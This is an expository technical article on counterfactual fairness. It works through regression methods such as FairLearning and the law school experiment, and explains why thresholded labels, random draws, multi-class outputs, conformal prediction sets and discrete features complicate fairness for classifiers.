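# Counterfactual fairness for classifiers: why methods built for regression are hard to transfer, and what can be used instead

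## Counterfactual fairness and how regression achieves it

A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another demographic group, with everything that group membership causes changed accordingly. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed this criterion for fields such as insurance, lending, hiring and policing, where a model's training data may reflect past discrimination. Here, A is the sensitive attribute, such as race or sex; X is everything else the model's owner observes about the person; Y is the outcome of interest; and Ŷ is the prediction.

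The cleanest results are for regression, where Ŷ is a real number such as a predicted grade. A classifier outputs a label such as "admit" or "reject", and several steps that take one line of algebra for a grade have no direct equivalent for a label. Identifying those steps requires going through the regression case in some detail.

Two neighbouring fields use the word "counterfactual" for different questions. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) describes counterfactual explanations as altered inputs that would change a prediction and so show a person how to obtain a different result. Fairness criteria about treatment outcomes concern what would happen to a person under different decisions.

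### Structural causal models and the three-step calculation

Structural causal models give a precise meaning to the phrase "had the person belonged to another group". Such a model has observed variables and background variables, which nothing in the model explains. Each observed variable has an equation that gives its value as a function of its direct causes and of background variables. Once the background variables have values, the equations determine all the observed ones. The model can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and a variable's descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

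Consider a student whose test score X depends on ability U and on group A, which is 0 or 1:

X = 70 − 8A + U

The 8 points stand for whatever disadvantage membership of group 1 brings, such as worse schooling. U measures ability in points above or below average and has the same distribution in both groups. A student in group 1 scores 66. To find the score that the same student would have had in group 0, one follows three steps, which Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, sets out for any structural model:

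1. Abduction: infer the background factors from the evidence. Here 66 = 70 − 8 + U, so U = 4.
2. Action: replace the equation for A with the constant A = 0 and leave every other equation alone.
3. Prediction: recompute the remaining variables. The counterfactual score is 70 + 4 = 74.

Abduction returned a single number because the equation for X can be solved for U, but in general it returns a probability distribution. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) gives an example with yes-or-no variables, in which a fire breaks out exactly when there is both oxygen and a lit match. Suppose each is present with probability 1/2, independently. An observer sees no fire and asks how likely one would have been had someone lit a match. The absence of fire rules out one of the four equally likely combinations, and oxygen is present in one of the remaining three, so the answer is 1/3. An experimenter who lights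 matches without first checking for a fire would start one half the time. If oxygen and a lit match always occur together, the experiment still gives 1/2, but the counterfactual probability falls to zero, because seeing no fire now means there was no oxygen. Computing a counterfactual therefore requires both the equations and the joint distribution of the background factors, and experiments alone do not supply these.

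### The definition, and the easiest way to meet it

Write Ŷ(A←a) for the prediction that results when the action step sets A to a. A predictor is counterfactually fair, in the definition of Kusner and colleagues, if for every observed combination of X = x and A = a

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for all y and for every other value a′ that A can take. Both sides condition on the same evidence about the same person, and only the value of A in the action step differs. The definition therefore does not compare two people who happen to have the same features. In the test example, two students who both scored 66 in different groups have abilities of −4 and +4, and nothing in the definition requires equal predictions for them. The equality is between distributions; a stricter version, which Kusner and colleagues considered and set aside, would require the two predictions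 to coincide with probability one.

The definition also does not require accuracy. Silva (2024), a co-author of the original paper, points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that a predictor which flips a coin satisfies it. Counterfactual fairness restricts the information that a predictor may use, and the designer can minimise any loss function within that restriction.

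The easiest way to satisfy the restriction is to predict only from variables that are not descendants of A. If W is not a descendant of A, changing A does not change W for any setting of the background factors. Any function g(W) therefore has the same distribution, given X = x and A = a, whichever value the action step assigns to A. Background variables such as U have no causes inside the model, so they are not descendants of A, and any function g(U) satisfies the restriction.

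This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The quantity X + 8A contains both the group and a feature that the group affects, yet it equals 70 + U and so is fair. Kusner and colleagues illustrate the point with car insurance. Aggressive driving U makes people prefer red cars and have accidents, while race A affects the preference for red cars and has no effect on accidents:

X = αA + βU, Y = γU

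In this model, an insurer who regresses accidents on car colour alone gets a non-zero coefficient on X, so changing a driver's race changes the premium. If the insurer also includes race, the coefficients are γ/β on X and −αγ/β on A. The prediction is then (γ/β)(αA + βU) − (αγ/β)A = γU, which does not depend on race, so including the sensitive attribute removes the unfairness caused by omitting it.

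The cancellation depends on race having no effect on Y. In a companion example about crime prediction, neighbourhood X depends on race because housing is segregated, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods raises arrests there, so Y = γU + θX. A regression on X and race A reproduces Y exactly, including the term θαA, so its predictions change with race. Ordinary regression is therefore not enough, and the designer has to keep the effect of race out of the inputs.

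Two objections concern the causal model. Some critics doubt that race or sex can be a cause, since nobody can intervene on them. Kusner and colleagues answer that an intervention on race is shorthand for several more specific changes, such as a change in how an employer perceives a name on an application. The other objection is that some effects of group membership may be acceptable. In the Berkeley admissions data, women applied to competitive courses more often than men did, and one may regard that choice as the applicant's own. The basic definition rules out all effects of group membership, while path-specific versions allow those that operate through such a choice and rule out the rest.

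### The learning algorithm and three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues turn the non-descendant result into a procedure called FairLearning, which takes training data and a causal model. In the abduction step, the algorithm draws several values of U from P(U | x, a) for each person and replaces the person's record with one copy per draw. It then fits a predictor g(U, W), where W stands for any observed features that do not descend from A, by minimising the average loss over the enlarged data set. For a new person, it reports the average of g over P(U | x, a). It uses the outcome Y only for fitting, because Y is unknown at prediction time. The predictor may be a logistic regression or a neural network, and the loss may be squared error or log-likelihood, so in principle the procedure also covers classifiers.

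How much the user must assume depends on where U comes from, and Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- Level 1 uses only observed features that do not descend from A. It needs a partial causal ordering and nothing more, but for attributes like race few such features exist.
- Level 2 postulates latent variables that influence the observed ones with some randomness, on the basis of domain knowledge. Information about X reaches the predictor through the distribution of U given x and a.
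- Level 3 postulates a fully deterministic model, for instance one in which each feature equals a function of its causes plus an error term. The error terms, computed from the data, become the inputs. Of the three levels it passes the most information to the predictor.

### Additive errors in numbers

At Level 3 the procedure reduces to two regressions. In an invented example, four students have known first-year grades Y, and the mean of their scores X is 70 in group 0 and 62 in group 1. Subtracting the group mean from each score leaves a residual, which serves as U. A least-squares fit of the grade on this residual gives Ŷ = 2.9 + 0.075U. For comparison, a fit on the raw score alone gives Ŷ = 2.9 + 0.0625(X − 66).

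| Student | Group A | Score X | Residual U | Grade Y | Counterfactual score | Ŷ from X: actual → counterfactual | Ŷ from U, in either group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 66 | −4 | 2.8 | 58 | 2.9 → 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Q | 0 | 74 | +4 | 3.4 | 66 | 3.4 → 2.9 | 3.2 |
| R | 1 | 58 | −4 | 2.4 | 66 | 2.4 → 2.9 | 2.6 |
| S | 1 | 66 | +4 | 3.0 | 74 | 2.9 → 3.4 | 3.2 |

The regression on the raw score does not use group as an input, but each student's prediction would still change by half a grade point if that student were in the other group. With the regression on the residual, the student's prediction would stay the same. This regression also gives P and S different predictions, although both scored 66, because S earned that score as a member of the disadvantaged group.

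Fairness reduces accuracy in this example. A regression on score and group together fits the four grades perfectly, the raw-score regression has a root mean squared error of about 0.07, and the residual regression has one of 0.2. The residual regression, which is the fair predictor, loses accuracy because it may not use the gap of 0.4 between the two groups' average grades.

The counterfactual scores depend on the assumption, built into X = 70 − 8A + U, that a student's error term U would be the same in either group. Silva contrasts this with a model in which the error is drawn separately for each value of A from the same distribution. No data, even from an experiment, can tell the two models apart. But under the second model, student S might have scored 71 or 78 in group 0, and the residual predictor would no longer be fair.

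### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested their procedure on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The features are the entrance examination score (LSAT) and the earlier grade-point average (GPA), the sensitive attributes are race and sex, and the target is the first-year average grade. They held out 20 per cent of the students for testing and compared four predictors, including "Full", which uses every feature as well as race and sex, and "Unaware", which leaves out race and sex. They could not use Level 1, because they consider LSAT, GPA and first-year grade all to be biased by race and sex.

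The Level 2 predictor, "Fair K", assumes a latent variable K, the student's knowledge, with a standard normal distribution. GPA and the first-year grade each follow a normal distribution and LSAT follows a Poisson distribution, and K, race and sex together determine the mean of each. A sampling program infers K for each student, and the predictor predicts the grade from K alone. The Level 3 predictor, "Fair Add", regresses GPA and LSAT separately on race and sex and predicts the grade from the two residuals, as in the four-student example.

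| Predictor | Inputs | Test error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K (Level 2) | inferred knowledge K | 0.929 |

The fair predictors' errors are about 5 and 6 per cent higher than Full's. All four errors are large, though, given that the standardised grade has a standard deviation of roughly one. Silva describes the data set as having a relatively low signal-to-noise ratio. Because even the unrestricted model predicts poorly, the small increase in error is weaker evidence that fairness sacrifices little accuracy.

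The best-known demonstration of counterfactual fairness is a regression. The 2017 paper describes the method as logistic regression, but the target is a continuous grade and the error is measured as root mean squared error. Silva's code for the same data uses linear regression. The experiment has no class labels and no threshold, so it doesn't show how often a fair classifier's decisions would change.

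Kusner and colleagues also checked the two baselines for unfairness. They assumed that the Level 2 model was true, fitted its parameters, generated data under the actual and the counterfactual race and sex, and compared the resulting distributions of predicted grades. For the Full baseline, the distributions differed for every counterfactual change of race but barely differed for sex, which has very little effect on GPA and LSAT in the fitted model. The Unaware baseline showed the same pattern, with smaller differences. Because the check assumes the causal model, it can detect unfairness under that model but cannot show that the model is right.

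The Level 3 model assumes that its residuals are independent of race and sex, which can be tested. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, reran the experiment with linear regression and squared loss on four groups formed by binary race and sex. A rank test found differences between the groups in the GPA residual (p = 0.013) and the LSAT residual (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸), but not in the inferred knowledge variable of Level 2 (p = 0.95). Subtracting a fitted mean removes a difference in average, but differences in spread remain in the residual, as does any interaction between race and sex that the equation leaves out. In Rosenblatt and Witter's run, Level 3 had a lower error (0.908) than the unaware model (0.933), the reverse of the original order, so gaps of this size are weak evidence of which method predicts better.

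### Why squared loss and additive noise keep this simple

With additive noise, abduction uses subtraction and prediction uses addition, so each person has exactly one value of U and one set of counterfactual features. FairLearning's last step, which averages over possible values of U, then has only one value to average. When several values of U fit a person's record, the actual and counterfactual records will usually imply different distributions of U, so the averages for the two records may differ.

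Squared loss simplifies the fitting. For any predictor g that uses only U,

E[(Y − g(U))²] = E[(Y − E[Y | U])²] + E[(E[Y | U] − g(U))²]

The first term on the right does not depend on g, so the best predictor is the conditional mean E[Y | U], which any regression method can estimate. If grades are real numbers, an average of grades is also a valid grade, so the predictor can output this mean. For the same reason, a designer can average over draws of U or over a person's predicted grades in each group.

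Later methods keep the same structure and make the regressions more flexible. *Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning* (2023) uses arbitrary machine-learning models to remove the effect of the sensitive attributes from both the features and the outcome, and applies the method to law students' grades. Its fairness claim still depends on the assumption that the effects of sensitive and non-sensitive variables add up without interacting.

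### Demographic parity and its conditional form

Demographic parity is an older criterion that needs no causal model. It requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group:

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′)

Conditional demographic parity requires the same among people with equal U:

P(Ŷ = y | U = u, A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | U = u, A = a′)

The conditional form is much closer to counterfactual fairness, and in one setting the two are equivalent. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a model in which ability U is independent of the group A, coursework X depends on U, A and noise, and U can be determined from X and A. The paper's counterfactual keeps the student's ability and redraws the noise, as if the student did the homework again beside a different neighbour.

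If U is independent of A, averaging the conditional form over U yields demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter derive parity from counterfactual fairness under this independence, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) reaches the same result for the Berkeley case without confounding. Counterfactual fairness does not imply parity when a predictor uses something that is associated with A but not caused by it. For example, the definition permits the use of a mother's race because it is a cause of her child's race and not a descendant of it, but the predictions will then differ between groups. Kusner and colleagues would normally add such a variable to A.

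Parity does not imply counterfactual fairness, even in the simplest model. In the example of the four students, a predictor could give 3.2 to the abler student and 2.6 to the weaker one in group 0, and the reverse in group 1. Both groups receive the same two grades, so parity holds, but every student's prediction would change by 0.6 in the other group. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that one can convert any predictor with parity into a counterfactually fair one by declaring its output to be the latent variable U. Silva replies that a number computed from the data does not become a cause of the data because someone calls it U. The example supports Silva's reply, because relabelling the predictions changes neither the students' abilities nor the reversal in group 1.

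### Three places where variables can be discrete

"Classification" can refer to categorical features, a categorical outcome, or a categorical prediction, and a problem can have one without the others. For example, a bank may predict default, a yes-or-no outcome, from continuous income data and report a continuous risk score. In the law school study, the outcome and the prediction are continuous, but the Level 2 model treats LSAT as a Poisson variable, which takes only whole numbers.

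Discrete features X make abduction harder. Suppose the school records only whether a student reached 65 points on the test. A student in group 0 who passed has a U of at least −5. The same student would have passed in group 1 only if U is at least 3, and we cannot tell from the record whether it is. Several counterfactuals are therefore consistent with one student's record, and we often cannot determine from the data how likely each one is.

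A discrete outcome Y changes how the model is fitted but not the counterfactual features, which are calculated from A and X alone. If Y is 1 for students who graduate and 0 for the rest, it can no longer be modeled as a mean plus an error independent of the inputs. At a graduation probability of p, the error can only be 1 − p or −p, so its distribution changes with p. The designer models the probability instead, usually with log-likelihood as the loss. With continuous features and recoverable U, the designer can still fit a fair score, meaning an estimated probability of the positive class.

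When the prediction Ŷ is discrete, the size of a change in the score no longer determines its effect on the decision. Suppose the school admits anyone whose predicted grade is at least 3.0 and uses the regression on raw scores. All four students' predictions move by half a point when their group changes, but only the decisions for Q and S flip. P and R stay below the threshold in both groups, so checking only the labels would reveal nothing wrong with their treatment. Equal scores always produce the same label, but even slightly different scores can fall on either side of the cut-off. Averaging no longer helps either, because the mean of "admit" and "reject" is not a decision. Generali Lince and colleagues assume that no single predicted value has positive probability, because a deterministic correction can then achieve fairness. A binary label violates this assumption because at least one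 of its two values must have positive probability.

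## Choosing what must not change: the probability, the label or each single decision

A classifier usually works in two steps. A model turns a person's record into a score, and a decision rule turns the score into a label, either by comparing it with a threshold or by a random draw. When the sensitive attribute changes from a to a′ and the features change with it from x to x′, a designer can try to hold any of three things constant:

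- **The score.** The person gets the same estimated probability in both worlds, the actual one and the counterfactual one.
- **The label distribution.** The person has the same chance of each label in both worlds. This is the definition of Kusner and colleagues, applied to labels.
- **Each single decision.** The label itself is the same in every realisation: P(Ŷ(A←a) = Ŷ(A←a′) | X = x, A = a) = 1.

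Equal decisions always give equal label distributions, but when decisions are partly random, equal label distributions can still produce different decisions. Equal scores give equal label distributions if the decision rule uses only the score, though equal labels don't guarantee equal scores.

### One threshold or several

Suppose a school admits every applicant whose estimated probability of graduating is at least 0.5. An applicant who would score 0.55 in one group and 0.95 in the other gets in either way. But if the school later awards scholarships by score, her group will affect the result.

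Group-specific thresholds can make decisions unfair even when the score is fair. If the school requires 0.5 from group 0 and 0.7 from group 1, every applicant with a score of at least 0.5 but below 0.7 would be admitted as a member of group 0 but not as a member of group 1. Group-specific thresholds can also produce fair decisions from a score that changes with the group. In the earlier test example, the raw result is X = 70 − 8A + U, which depends on the group A. A threshold of 70 for group 0 and 62 for group 1 admits exactly the students with U ≥ 0, which is fair. A designer therefore has to check the score and thresholds together, especially when adjusting thresholds by group to satisfy another criterion.

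### Why small gaps in the score can flip many labels

Estimated scores are rarely exactly equal in the two worlds. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, measure the violation by the total effect, the average absolute difference between a person's two predictions. In their classification tasks the prediction is the probability that Y = 1. If one applies the same formula to labels coded 0 and 1, each difference is either 0 or 1, and the average is the flip rate. The two numbers can be far apart:

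| Everyone's two scores | Total effect on the score | Flip rate at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.02 | 100% |
| 0.55 and 0.95 | 0.40 | 0% |

A small total effect on the score does limit the flip rate if people's scores are spread out. Suppose that no one's score changes by more than ε, and that the density of actual scores is at most M, so that an interval of length ℓ contains at most a share Mℓ of the people. A label flips only if the threshold t lies between the person's two scores. The actual score must then lie between t − ε and t + ε. This interval has length 2ε, so

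flip rate ≤ 2Mε.

With M = 2 and ε = 0.01, at most 4 per cent of labels flip. The bound does not apply to the first row of the table, because every score there is exactly 0.49 or 0.51 and no finite M exists. Only the density of scores near the threshold matters, so a designer who can adjust the threshold can reduce flips by placing it where few people score.

The bound uses the largest gap, but studies usually report the average, which gives a weaker guarantee. A person's label can flip only if their gap is at least the distance from their actual score to the threshold. If a share F of people flip, these distances are smallest when their scores are as close to the threshold as the density allows, within F/(2M) on either side. Their gaps then add at least F²/(4M) to the average gap, the total effect T, so F ≤ 2√(MT). With M = 2, up to 8 per cent of labels can flip if the largest gap is 0.02,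 and up to 40 per cent if the average gap is 0.02.

### Labels drawn by chance

Some classifiers draw labels at random, for instance because many people share exactly the same score and exact fairness requires admitting only a fraction of them. Suppose an applicant has acceptance probability p in both worlds. The label distribution is then fair. Whether the two decisions agree depends on how the draws are related:

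- With a separate, independent draw in each world, the decisions disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50 per cent at p = 0.5 and still 18 per cent at p = 0.9.
- With one shared draw, they never disagree. The school draws a number between 0 and 1 and admits the applicant in either world if the number is below p.
- With opposed draws, they can always disagree. A school that tosses a hidden coin and admits members of group 0 on heads and members of group 1 on tails gives everyone a probability of 0.5, yet every single decision would be reversed in the other group.

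Kusner and colleagues preferred to require equal distributions partly because they doubted that independent randomness in each world is unfair. Nobody observes both worlds, so outcomes alone cannot distinguish a shared draw from an independent one. But an auditor who runs the classifier once on the actual record and once on the counterfactual record, with independent draws, will see decisions flip at a rate of 2p(1 − p) even if the classifier is perfectly fair, where p is the probability of a positive decision. The auditor should therefore compare probabilities or fix the random seed. A school that wants equal decisions can tie the draw to something that group membership does not affect, such as a number assigned by lottery. A seed computed from the applicant's record would not work because it would change along with the features.

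Choosing the threshold at random can also make the expected decision change gradually with the score instead of jumping at a cut-off. In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, Zuo and Khalili (2026) study a different criterion, which requires the difference between two people's expected outcomes to be at most a constant times the difference between their features. In their setting, applicants can spend resources to improve their features. They prove that a fixed threshold violates the criterion however large the constant is, provided that the score responds sufficiently to the features, because two almost identical applicants can fall on either side of the cut-off. A random threshold with a bounded density can satisfy the criterion.

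The same argument applies to a person and their counterfactual. If the threshold's density is at most L, two scores that differ by ε lead to acceptance probabilities that differ by at most Lε. For example, if the threshold is spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, then L = 5, and scores of 0.49 and 0.51 give acceptance probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55. If the school uses the same draw of the threshold in both worlds, the decisions differ with probability 0.10 instead of 1. With independent draws, they differ with probability 0.505. Randomizing the threshold also makes some decisions arbitrary, since the school now turns away an applicant with a score of 0.59 one time in twenty. To limit the loss of accuracy, Zuo and Khalili divide the range of thresholds into bins and use linear programming to find the most accurate distribution that respects the cap on density.

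### Replayed and re-sampled noise

A similar choice arises for the features. In the earlier homework example, the counterfactual keeps the student's ability and re-samples the noise, such as a distraction on the day. A counterfactual with replayed noise also keeps the noise that occurred.

In *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, Plečko and Meinshausen (2019) carry all of the chance influences on a person over into the counterfactual. They assume that a woman who is better educated than 60 per cent of women would, as a man, have been better educated than 60 per cent of men. Generali Lince and colleagues instead re-sample the chance influences in both the actual and the counterfactual world, so a student's coursework can differ even when the student's group stays the same. They want this because it averages out accidents that say little about the student.

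A classifier can be fair under re-sampling but unfair under replay. Suppose that, among students of equal ability, a school admits the luckiest 30 per cent in group 0 and the unluckiest 30 per cent in group 1. Under re-sampling, each student has a 30 per cent chance of admission in either group. Under replay, 60 per cent of these students would receive a different decision in the other group.

An example from Silva allows all the intermediate cases. The predictor is a student's standardised result, meaning the distance from the student's own group mean in standard deviations. A student's results in the two worlds follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, which no data can reveal. If the actual result is z, the counterfactual result has mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². Now let a school admit everyone above the mean of their own group. By a standard property of the normal distribution,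 the share of students whose decision would differ in the other world is arccos(ρ)/π:

| Correlation ρ | Decisions that differ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 100% |

Full replay corresponds to ρ = 1. If re-sampled noise makes up a tenth of the variance in results and ability makes up the rest, ρ is 0.9. The data cannot exclude the last row, even if it looks far-fetched. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, construct two models of employees' performance, −A + U and −A + (−1)^A·U, where U is normal with mean zero. Both models have the same causal graph and generate the same data, but in the second, the people who do best in one group would have done worst in the other.

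At ρ = 0.9, whether the classifier counts as fair also depends on whether the noise in the actual result is redrawn. Silva leaves the actual result as it was, so the actual decision is certain while the counterfactual one is not, and the classifier counts as unfair. Generali Lince and colleagues would redraw the noise on both sides, and the classifier then counts as fair because students of equal ability have equal chances in the two groups. On their view, the 14 per cent is the rate at which decisions would change if the same students repeated the test in their own group. Re-sampling therefore suits noise that would change on a second attempt. It is harder to defend for a lasting trait that the model does not explain, because the student would presumably keep that trait.

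### Whether the definition concerns individuals or distributions

Plečko and Bareinboim argue that the original definition is ambiguous. On the individual reading, the prediction must be the same in both worlds for every value u of the background factors. On the distributional reading, the probabilities must agree given the person's record, and this requires only that the individual differences average to zero:

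Σᵤ [Ŷ(A←a, u) − Ŷ(A←a′, u)] · P(u | x, a) = 0

They trace the confusion to the notation, which puts the background factors inside a probability even though nothing remains random once u is fixed. In their supplement, Kusner and colleagues treat U as a random variable whose distribution depends on the record, which supports the distributional reading. They use "individual-level" to mean only that the definition does not compare two different people.

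The objection to averaging is serious, because Kusner and colleagues made the same argument against a weaker criterion. They rejected the requirement that the acceptance rate be the same whether everyone is assigned to one group or to the other, because strong discrimination against half the population could offset favouritism towards the other half. Under the formula, the same offsetting could in principle occur among the values of u that fit a single record.

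For classifiers there is little room for this. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two readings coincide in an invertible model, where the record leaves only one possible u. Many models that are not invertible allow a similar conclusion. Let X₀ and X₁ be the features a person would have in groups 0 and 1, with noise replayed, and let f₀ and f₁ be the acceptance probabilities that a classifier assigns to those two records. Assume that group membership is independent of the background factors. Fairness to members of group 0 requires E[f₁ | X₀] = f₀, and fairness to members of group 1 requires E[f₀ | X₁] = f₁. Multiplying the first equation by f₀ and the second by f₁, and then averaging, gives

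E[f₀f₁] = E[f₀²] = E[f₁²], and therefore E[(f₀ − f₁)²] = 0.

The two acceptance probabilities are thus equal for practically every person, not just on average. Under these assumptions, if a classifier uses only the record, equal distributions can mask opposite decisions only through its final random draw, as at the school with the hidden coin. Without a random draw, equal distributions imply equal decisions.

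The stricter readings also rely more on the causal model. Plečko and Meinshausen distinguish "population" fairness, which in their setting is demographic parity, from "strong" fairness, which requires the same prediction for every u. Their method transforms the data by preserving quantiles. It achieves both kinds of fairness if the quantile assumption is true, but only population fairness if the assumption is false.

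### Two classes and more than two

Classification is easier than regression in one respect. The mean of a yes-or-no label is the probability of "yes", which determines the whole distribution, so if the means are equal in the two worlds, the distributions are equal too. Predicted grades can have equal means but different distributions. For example, a grade that is always 3.0 has the same mean as a grade that is 2.0 or 4.0 with equal probability.

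The advantage disappears with more than two classes. With k classes, k − 1 probabilities must match, and the last one follows because they sum to one. Numbering the classes and matching the average number is not enough, since "always class 2" and "class 1 or class 3 with equal probability" have the same average. Matching only the probability of one favoured class is not enough either, because the probabilities of the other classes can still change.

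Most multi-class models output the class with the highest probability, and that choice can jump just as a thresholded label can. If the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 in one world and 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33 in the other, the label changes although no probability moves by more than 0.01. When each probability can move by up to ε, the label is guaranteed to stay the same only if the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by more than 2ε. Drawing the class at random from the model's probabilities avoids the jump but makes independent draws disagree more often. If both worlds have the same class probabilities q₁, …, qₖ, the draws disagree with probability 1 − Σqᵢ², which is 90 per cent for ten equally likely classes.

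### Holding a set of labels constant

A classifier may also output a set of plausible labels and leave the choice to a person. Conformal prediction builds such sets so that they contain the true label with a chosen probability, say 90 per cent. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) extends counterfactual fairness to these sets by requiring that, for every label, the probability that the set includes it is the same in both worlds.

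The ordinary method starts with a trained classifier and a separate calibration sample of people whose labels are known. For each person, it computes how badly the true label fits, for example as one minus the probability that the classifier gave to that label. With 99 people and a target of 90 per cent, the cut-off is the 90th smallest of these misfits. A new person's set contains every label whose misfit is no larger than the cut-off. If the new person is exchangeable with the calibration sample, meaning that the order in which people arrive carries no information, the misfit of their true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the set contains the true label at least 90 per cent of the time. This rate is an average over everyone and may be lower for some groups.

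Guldogan and colleagues change only the misfit. For each label, they compute it on the actual record and on the counterfactual record, then take the mean, maximum or minimum of the two values. Suppose a classifier assigns "nurse" a probability of 0.7 from a woman's biography and 0.4 from its male counterpart. The misfits are 0.3 and 0.6, so at a cut-off of 0.5 the ordinary set would include "nurse" only for the woman. The mean is 0.45 starting from either biography, so the new method either includes "nurse" for both or excludes it for both. This requires an invertible model, so that both records produce the same pair. The coverage guarantee still holds because the method treats calibration records and new records the same way.

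The test used a synthetic task with ten classes and a target of 90 per cent. Disparity is the fraction of distinct labels across a person's two sets that appear in only one of them. The last column shows the disparity with random noise added to the background factors used for the counterfactuals.

| Method | Accuracy of the top label | Coverage | Average set size | Disparity | Disparity, noisy counterfactuals |
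|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 0.730 | 0.905 | 2.03 | 0.642 | 0.642 |
| Union of the sets from both worlds | 0.730 | 0.936 | 3.12 | 0 | 0.260 |
| Classifier trained on U only | 0.589 | 0.907 | 2.70 | 0 | 0.345 |
| Weighted average of both worlds' predictions | 0.571 | 0.905 | 2.53 | 0 | 0.263 |
| Combined misfit, mean | 0.730 | 0.904 | 2.54 | 0 | 0.259 |
| Combined misfit, maximum | 0.730 | 0.935 | 3.70 | 0.038 | 0.230 |

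The zeros in the disparity column follow from the mathematics, so the set sizes and the noisy results are more informative. With the mean, fairness adds about half a label per set. The averaged predictions, from the method of Zhou and colleagues, give sets of practically the same size. The new method has the advantage of needing no retraining and keeping the original classifier's accuracy of 0.730. But that is the accuracy of the single most probable label, which is still unfair because the classifier's total effect is 0.543 both before and after the method is applied. With noisy counterfactuals, disparity falls by more than half but stays well above zero.

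The results on real text are similar. The task was to predict one of 28 professions from a biography, with gender as the sensitive attribute and a target of 97.5 per cent. The mean reduced disparity from 0.199 to zero, while the average set grew from 3.31 to 3.49 professions. With noisy counterfactuals, the disparity was 0.109. Guldogan and colleagues created the counterfactuals by reversing the gender component of a numerical representation of the text. The zero disparity therefore applies to these altered representations, which may differ from the biographies the same people would have had if their gender had been different.

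The one non-zero entry among the fair methods, 0.038 for the maximum, comes from a later step that fills each empty set with the original classifier's most probable label, which can differ between the two worlds. Inserting the label with the smallest combined misfit instead would avoid the problem. A person who picks from a fair set the label that the original classifier ranks highest would reintroduce the unfairness in the same way.

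## Working out counterfactual features when variables are discrete

A continuous test score with additive noise has a single counterfactual value, but a pass (X = 1) or fail (X = 0) is compatible with more than one counterfactual value.

An invertible model cannot represent this situation because, within a group, it matches each value of X to exactly one value of U. A feature with two values therefore allows only two values of U. If U is richer, such as ability measured in points, many values of U give the same X, so knowing X is not enough to recover U.

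### Four kinds of student

Suppose that 60 per cent of students pass in group 0 and 40 per cent in group 1. Assume also that group membership is unconfounded, meaning that it shares no causes with the test result. Then 60 per cent of all students would pass if everyone belonged to group 0, and 40 per cent if everyone belonged to group 1. Let X₀ and X₁ be the results that one student would get in the two groups, with all chance influences replayed, and let q be the share of students who would pass in either group. The pass rates then fix the other shares:

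| Kind of student | X₀ | X₁ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in either group | 1 | 1 | q |
| Passes only in group 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 − q |
| Passes only in group 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 − q |
| Fails in either group | 0 | 0 | q |

No share can be negative, so q lies between 0 and 0.4. The pass rates restrict it no further.

A student in group 1 who failed would have passed in group 0 with probability (0.6 − q)/0.6, which is 1/3 if q = 0.4 and 1 if q = 0.

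The classifier Ŷ = X admits everyone who passed. Its decision flips for students who would pass in only one of the groups, so the flip rate is 1 − 2q, which lies between 20 and 100 per cent. The classifier is unfair for every possible q, but the number of people affected could vary by a factor of five.

A stranger rule outputs X in group 0 and 1 − X in group 1, so it admits students who passed in group 0 and students who failed in group 1. It admits 60 per cent of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. Its decision flips for students whose result would be the same in either group, who make up a share 2q of all students. The same data are consistent with q = 0, where the rule is counterfactually fair, and with q = 0.4, where its decision flips for 80 per cent of students.

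### Why experiments do not settle the answer

A larger sample would give more precise estimates of 0.6 and 0.4, but neither it nor a randomised experiment would narrow the range for q. If researchers assigned students to groups at random, they would observe X₀ for one half and X₁ for the other, but never both for the same student. In this example they would find the same two pass rates. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) applies the argument to race. Even if researchers agreed on a way to randomise race, which many people doubt is possible, they could not observe the same individual with a different race.

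This difficulty is general. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, cite a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues that neither observations nor experiments determine counterfactuals without further assumptions. Experiments are enough to answer questions about groups, such as how much the pass rate would fall if everyone belonged to group 1. That fall is 20 percentage points, whatever the value of q.

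Vlontzos, Kainz and Gilligan-Lee (2021), in *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks*, give a medical example with the same structure. People with a certain risk factor get a disease with probability 2/3, and people without it with probability 1/3. Two models reproduce these rates:

| How a person responds | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Ill only with the risk factor | 1/2 | 1/3 |
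| Never ill | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Always ill | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Ill only without the risk factor | 1/6 | 0 |

For someone who is ill and does not have the risk factor, the first model implies that exposure would have prevented the illness with probability 1/2, while the second implies that it would have made no difference. An epidemiologist who believes that the risk factor never protects anyone would reject the first model, but this belief has to come from outside the data.

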